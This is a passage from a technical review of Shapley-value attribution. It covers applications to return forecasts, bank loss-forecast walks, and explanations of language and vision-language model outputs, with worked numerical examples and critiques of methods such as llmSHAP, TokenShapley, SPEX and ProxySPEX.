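The contributions changed over time. The risk and momentum groups usually helped until 2002 and often hurt after that, while earnings, seasonal momentum and investment helped throughout. An investor relying on the full-period ranking would have overrated momentum in recent years. Because the Sharpe ratio is a ratio, its full-period value isn't an average of its values for shorter periods, so Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had to compute the shorter-period values separately.

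They also tried a method that needs less computation. It breaks the link between one group of predictors and the forecasts, then records the change in performance. Its results often differed substantially from the Shapley values and did not add up to the total gain. They prefer the Shapley values for their formal properties, which is reasonable if the aim is to divide the gain among the groups. The disagreement doesn't show which method better predicts what would happen if an investor rebuilt the model without one of the groups.

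### Explaining why two forecasts differ

US banks project credit losses under Federal Reserve scenarios for stress tests, and separately estimate lifetime loan losses for their financial accounts. For both, Mei and Lin divide the difference between the results of two runs among five kinds of input: the loans, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the managers' adjustments.

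Banks commonly explain the gap with a walk, in which they switch one input at a time from its old version to its new one and record each change in the forecast. These changes always add up to the gap, but the amount credited to each input depends on the order of the switches. Suppose a portfolio grows from $10 billion to $12 billion while the projected loss rate rises from 2% to 3%. The forecast loss rises from $200 million to $360 million.

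| Order of changes | Credit to portfolio | Credit to scenario |
|---|---|---|
| portfolio, then scenario | $40 million | $120 million |
| scenario, then portfolio | $60 million | $100 million |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$50 million** | **$110 million** |

Mei and Lin recommend the average when there are few enough inputs to compute it. This application avoids one of the main difficulties in attributing a single forecast, the choice of baseline, because an absent input takes its value from the earlier run and the bank has to explain the difference from that run. With $k$ inputs and both runs already available, computing exact values takes $2^k - 2$ extra runs, or 30 for five inputs.

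Splitting each of those five inputs into three parts would raise the number of runs to 32,766. Owen values, which keep the parts of each input together, would need at most 510. Mei and Lin stress that Owen values need fewer runs because they use a different rule for dividing the gap, so a bank should fix the groups before it sees the results. Otherwise someone could choose the grouping that makes a favoured explanation look larger.

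The harder problem is that some mixtures of old and new inputs can't run. A new model may need a data field that last year's loan file doesn't contain, or a manager's adjustment may make sense only under one scenario. Mei and Lin advise merging such inputs into one player. Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs, but it requires a smooth path from the old inputs to the new ones, and no such path exists between two versions of a model's code.

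## Experiments with language models

When the forecaster is a language model, the players can be single tokens of the prompt or larger pieces, such as sentences, documents or parts of an image. The experimenter also has to choose how to turn the model's text output into a numerical payoff, a step that is unnecessary for a load forecaster, whose output is a number that can serve directly as the payoff.

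### Three payoffs for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who chairs a company and gives it two articles, an outdated one that names Ruiz and a current one that names Berg. Given both articles, the model answers "The chair is Ruiz". The numbers below are invented.

| Articles kept | Probability of "Ruiz" | Probability of "Berg" | Newly generated answer | Its similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
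| none | 1/8 | 1/4 | The prompt doesn't name the chair | 0.5 |
| outdated | 1/2 | 1/8 | The chair is Ruiz | 1 |
| current | 1/16 | 1/2 | The chair is Berg | 0.9 |
| both | 1/2 | 1/4 | The chair is Ruiz | 1 |

Each of the three payoffs gives different credits (the logarithms are base 2):

| Payoff | Outdated article | Current article |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original response | +2.5 | −0.5 |
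| Log-probability of the correct answer | −1 | +1 |
| Similarity of the new answer to the original | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Attributing the log-probability of the original response shows why the model gave that answer, while attributing the log-probability of the correct answer shows what made the model more or less accurate, as in any loss-based attribution. Similarity is a vaguer measure, based on how much the generated text changes. In the example, similarity gives the current article positive credit even though that article leads the model to a different answer, because a sentence naming Berg resembles a sentence naming Ruiz more than a refusal does.

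Similarity needs only the text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Fixing the response can give credit even to parts of the prompt that only affect style, because a coalition may lead the model to the same answer in different words, which makes the original wording improbable.

Researchers also remove words in different ways, such as deleting them or replacing them with a marker for an unknown word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* instead averages over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This conditional replacement suits the paper's leave-one-out score, which has one gap at a time, but Shapley values need coalitions with many gaps, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even two gaps have 10 billion possible fillings.

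### When the model's answers are random

Most language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how this randomness affects Shapley values whose payoff is the similarity of a new answer to the original.

Take two players, $a$ and $b$, with a payoff of 0.2 for neither, 0.5 for $b$ alone and 1 for both. With $a$ alone, the model sometimes gives an answer that scores 0.8 and sometimes one that scores 0.6. Both players' values use this payoff:

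$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\left[v(a) - 0.2\right] + \tfrac12\left[1 - 0.5\right], \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12\left[0.5 - 0.2\right] + \tfrac12\left[1 - v(a)\right].$$

| Answer for $a$ alone | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawn twice: 0.8 for $\phi_a$, then 0.6 for $\phi_b$ | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| stored: 0.8 for both | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| stored: 0.6 for both | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

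The credits should add up to 0.8. If the program queries the model again each time it needs a payoff, $v(a)$ no longer cancels and the sum can be wrong. Storing one answer per coalition restores the sum, but a user who sees only one run can't tell that another would have split the credit differently. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model look less random than it is.

They also prove that the null-player axiom holds with or without storage, but only for the payoffs actually observed. If the model ignores a symptom, the answers with and without it are still separate random draws, and their chance differences give the symptom some credit.

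Averaging several answers per coalition reduces this noise, but Naudot and colleagues point out that the credits still don't add up if the program draws new answers for every player. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it for every player makes them add up. With ten players, the redrawing method takes 10,240 model calls, one for every coalition and player. The same number of calls would allow ten stored answers for each of the 1,024 coalitions. The credits' random error would then be about a third as large, and the spread of the ten answers would show how random the model is.

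The paper's experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a low randomness setting. Each prompt listed 4 to 10 of a patient's symptoms, which were the players, and asked for the most likely disease. The researchers treated the redrawn Shapley values as the standard and measured how closely three methods that need less computation matched them: stored answers, leave-one-out, and a sliding window of three symptoms.

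The stored-answer method matched the standard most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out was the least consistent, and the window method was in between. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both full Shapley methods and roughly linearly for the other two. With ten symptoms, leave-one-out needs 11 answers and the window method needs at most 64.

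This is a small test, with one model, one dataset and two timing runs for each number of symptoms. The standard is random, so a mismatch can come from noise in either set of credits. Cosine similarity, the measure of agreement, can also be fairly high for two sets of positive credits that rank the inputs differently. For example, credits of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a similarity of 0.67 to the same credits in reverse order.

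### How a sliding window breaks the axioms

The window method computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring players at a time and averages each player's values over the windows that contain it. Naudot and colleagues show with a four-player game that this breaks efficiency and symmetry. The payoff is 1 for $\{a,b\}$, 1 for $\{b,c\}$, 2 for all four players and 0 for every other coalition. The windows are $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{c,d\}$.

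| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Window, with players outside it absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Window, with players outside it present | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |

The middle row shows the paper's calculation, but its algorithm keeps the players that are outside the window, which gives the last row. In both rows, the sums are wrong, and $a$ and $c$ get different credits although swapping them would leave the game unchanged. Player $a$ is at the edge and appears in one window, while $c$ appears in two. Listing the same symptoms in another order could therefore change their credits even if the model's answers stayed the same.

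### Answers given without looking at the image

Models that take both pictures and text sometimes answer from expectation. Asked about the colour of bananas that are visibly not yellow, such a model may still say "yellow". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses Shapley values to measure this habit. The players are the words of the question and patches of the image, and the payoff is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S).$$

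Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution over the possible answers given only the text, $p_S$ is its distribution given the players in $S$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A player gets positive credit for pulling the model towards its text-only answer. The credits are combined into one bias score per question, which is roughly the average credit of the words minus the amount that the average image patch pulls the model away from the text-only answer.

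One experiment tested nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, a set of pictures that defy common sense, each with a statement to judge true or false. Accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores to 15% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher bias score than a randomly chosen right one 84% of the time. For one of the models, this figure was only 63% and 64% on two sets of ordinary pictures.

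The benchmark's design explains part of the strong result. Each question has only two possible answers, and the pictures contradict common sense, so the text-only answer is usually wrong. A model that stays close to its text-only answer will therefore usually be wrong too. The total distance from the text-only answer might predict errors just as well, without being divided among words and patches. Comparing the two predictors would show what the Shapley values add.

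The researchers also tried the log-probability of the correct answer as the payoff. On held-out cases, the score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, at 99% on the benchmark and 96% on one of the ordinary sets. This is nearly automatic because the payoff is calculated using the correct answer. With two options, the model is wrong whenever it gives that answer a probability below one half.

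The method of removing image patches affected the size of the scores more than their order. Across six methods, one model's average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61, but each alternative ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the main method, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

A second network, trained to predict the credits with less computation, took 0.13 seconds per case, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The two methods' bias scores had a correlation of 0.99. Because the bias score is a summary, this doesn't show that the network's credits for single words and patches are equally accurate. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions took 3.3 seconds and matched the 1,500-coalition scores slightly better than the network did.

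### One attribution for each output token

The experiments cover single-token answers, but an appendix extends the game to longer ones. The model first writes its full answer, $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The payoff for position $t$ has the same form as before, but both distributions are now over the token that follows $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$. These earlier tokens stay in place for every coalition. The result is a table with one row per player and one column per output token.

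This adds little computation. A single run on a reduced prompt followed by the original answer gives the next-token distributions at all positions. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 20, each run processes 2% more tokens.

Keeping the earlier output fixed has the same effect here as in a numerical forecast that uses its own earlier predictions as inputs. Once a model has written "Eiffel", the word "Tower" follows with or without the picture, so the picture gets almost no credit for "Tower" but should get credit for "Eiffel". The researchers suggest plotting the bias score along the answer, since a rising score could show that a model starts by using the picture and gradually shifts to guessing, but they have not yet tested this.

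### Reasoning between the prompt and the answer

Reasoning models write intermediate text, often very long, before they answer. This makes the choice of what to keep fixed much more important.

Suppose a prompt includes the fact that a train leaves at three. The model works out in its reasoning that a two-hour journey ends at five, then answers "five". The payoff is the log-probability of "five".

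| Kept | Probability of "five" |
|---|---|
| neither the fact nor the reasoning | 0.1 |
| the fact | 0.4 |
| the reasoning | 0.8 |
| both | 0.8 |

There are three ways to attribute the answer, with these credits in base-2 logarithms:

| Treatment of the reasoning | Credit to the fact | Credit to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| kept in place for every coalition | 0 | not a player |
| treated as a player | 1 | 2 |
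| written again for every coalition | 3 | not a player |

With the original reasoning in place, the fact is no longer needed, because the reasoning already contains the result. The last row assumes that the model can't work out the arrival time without the fact, so the probability drops back to 0.1. This row answers the question most users have, which is what in the prompt led to the answer. It also takes the most computation. For an answer $y$, the payoff is

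$$v(S) = \log \sum_{r} p(r \mid x_S)\,p(y \mid x_S, r),$$

where $x_S$ is the reduced prompt and $r$ runs over all reasoning texts the model might write. One can only estimate the sum, by generating several reasoning texts for each coalition and averaging the probabilities they give to the answer. Naudot and colleagues name the computation as a growing obstacle for such models and suggest treating the reasoning steps themselves as players.

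*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which performs attribution within a reasoning text but does not use Shapley values. It divides the text into units and estimates how much each unit affects the log-probability of later ones. The number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's rankings did better than other methods' rankings in perturbation tests, which resemble the deletion tests for numerical forecasters. The structure of the reasoning also differed noticeably between models and between subjects.

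These results can show that, within a given piece of reasoning, a later step is affected by an earlier one, but the model might have reached the same conclusion through other steps if it had never written the earlier one.

### A nearest-neighbour substitute for the model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) handles long prompts without running the language model on coalitions. It stores each token in the supplied documents with a list of numbers that represents the text before it. To attribute a word of the response, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the text before that word. A coalition's payoff is 1 if its closest context was followed by the same token as in the response, and 0 otherwise.

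Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for this game. Suppose a response contains "1932" and the three closest contexts, from nearest to furthest, were followed by "1932", "1945" and "1932". The credits are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The second is negative because adding "1945" after the third token but before the first makes a correct prediction wrong.

| Test | TokenShapley | Similarity of internal states | ContextCite, 64 samples |
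|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, accuracy | 92.5% | 83.9% | – |
| Verifiability-Granular, accuracy | 82.2% | 70.8% | – |
| Looking up a value by its key, accuracy | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, F1 score | 0.417 | 0.178 | 0.405 |
| News summaries, drop in log-probability | 1.01 | 0.72 | 1.38 |

The accuracies and the drop in log-probability are for Llama 3. ContextCite, an earlier method, removes random sets of sentences from the prompt and fits a linear model to the effects.

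The first four tests check whether a method finds the passage that supports the answer, which helps a reader verify a claim. But the model may have produced the answer from its training rather than from the passage. Only the last test removes the highest-ranked sentences and measures how much the language model's probability of generating the original summary falls. On that test, TokenShapley did worse than ContextCite with 64 samples but better than ContextCite with 8. Xiao and colleagues note that ContextCite directly optimises this measure.

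Under the substitute payoff, TokenShapley can give a token positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. If the model adds 12 and 30 and answers "42", neither number can receive positive credit. The method therefore suits answers copied from the prompt much better than answers worked out from it.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows (2026)* extends several methods, including TokenShapley, to separate the influence of the prompt from knowledge stored in the model. It discards negative credits and divides the rest by their total. With $k$ pieces of context, a piece counts as a source for the answer if its share is at least $1/k$, and the method assigns the others to stored knowledge. But the shares add up to one, so if any credit is positive, at least one piece reaches the threshold, and the rule can't detect that a model ignored the whole prompt.

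### Joint effects in long prompts

Words often matter in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing either "never" or "fails" makes the sentence negative, while removing both leaves it roughly positive. If the payoff is +1 with both words or neither, and −1 with only one, each word's Shapley value is zero, even though removing either one alone reverses the sentiment.

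SPEX looks for such combinations in inputs of up to about 1,000 pieces. It writes the payoff as

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\,F(T),$$

where the term for a set of words $T$ is added when an even number of its words are present and subtracted when the number is odd. In the example, $F$ is 1 for the pair and 0 for everything else. There are $2^n$ possible terms, but for language models a small number usually account for most of the output. SPEX chooses which words to hide so that the large terms leave distinct patterns in the outputs, and then identifies those terms with an algorithm from error-correcting codes.

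For generated text, the payoff is the average log-probability per token of the original response. On three datasets, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to about 20% better than methods that give each input a single score. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way effect was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. As with TokenShapley, these labels show what the answer requires, which may differ from what the model used.

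SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when several words have a large joint effect, smaller sets of the same words usually have large effects too. Decision trees find such patterns easily because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore hides random words, records the model's outputs, fits a collection of trees to them, and reads the terms $F(T)$ from the trees. One can then calculate Shapley values without any more model calls:

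$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

Sets with an even number of words contribute nothing, so "never" and "fails" get zero. The values are exact for the trees but only approximate for the language model.

On average, ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model fitted to the same data. It still takes considerable computation. The tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs of the language model, or about 4,100 to 16,400 runs for 256 words. Butler and colleagues also found that the trees do poorly when a group of words has a joint effect but smaller groups within it do not.

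They report that ordinary SHAP values reconstructed the outputs worse than a constant would. But Shapley values are designed to divide a total, not to predict every coalition's payoff. For example, if an answer requires all ten sentences of a prompt, each sentence gets a tenth of the credit. Adding up the credits of five sentences predicts half the full payoff, but the actual payoff with only those five is zero. The reconstruction test also typically hides about half of the input, so a high score partly reflects how the model responds to garbled prompts.

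The SPEX paper also examines a wrong answer to a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. With the log-odds of the correct answer as the payoff, SHAP gave the most negative credits to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that these two occurrences had a negative joint effect with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version. That is plausible, and replacing the words for the vehicle and the lever would be an easy test.

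### Acting on the attributions

A stronger check is to change the model or the prompt as the attributions suggest and see what happens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* includes two such experiments.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned eight models on ordinary yes-or-no questions about pictures, with an added penalty for a high bias score. Accuracy on the pictures that defy common sense was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. So training can change what the score measures, and this change affects behaviour. But the training treated the whole question as one player and the whole image as another, so the result doesn't test the credits of single words or patches. The models may also have learned to distrust their expectations instead of looking more carefully. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures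 would help distinguish between these explanations.

In the other experiment, a second language model proposed instructions to put before each question, and the search kept the one with the lowest bias score. This corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers (30%), compared with 7 for a neutral instruction. The comparison favors the method because the search considered up to 38 prompts per question and, with only two options, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Running the same search on questions the model had answered correctly would show how many of those answers it makes wrong.

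Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to a model's attention heads, the parallel units within a Transformer's attention layers. The heads were the players, and the payoff was the accuracy of Llama 3.1 on 120 multiple-choice history questions. They switched off 5,000 random sets of heads in a group of three layers with 96 heads, then used the fitted effects to predict which heads were best to remove. On 111 other questions, the resulting models were more accurate than models whose heads were removed using a linear method or the best of 5,000 random sets. Joint effects between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

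This is good causal evidence for the fitted effects, because the researchers removed the heads and tested the result on new questions. It doesn't directly test credits for words in a prompt, since the players were parts of the network. One could test those credits similarly by blocking the internal connections from a highly credited word to the answer, while leaving the prompt intact, and seeing whether the answer changes.
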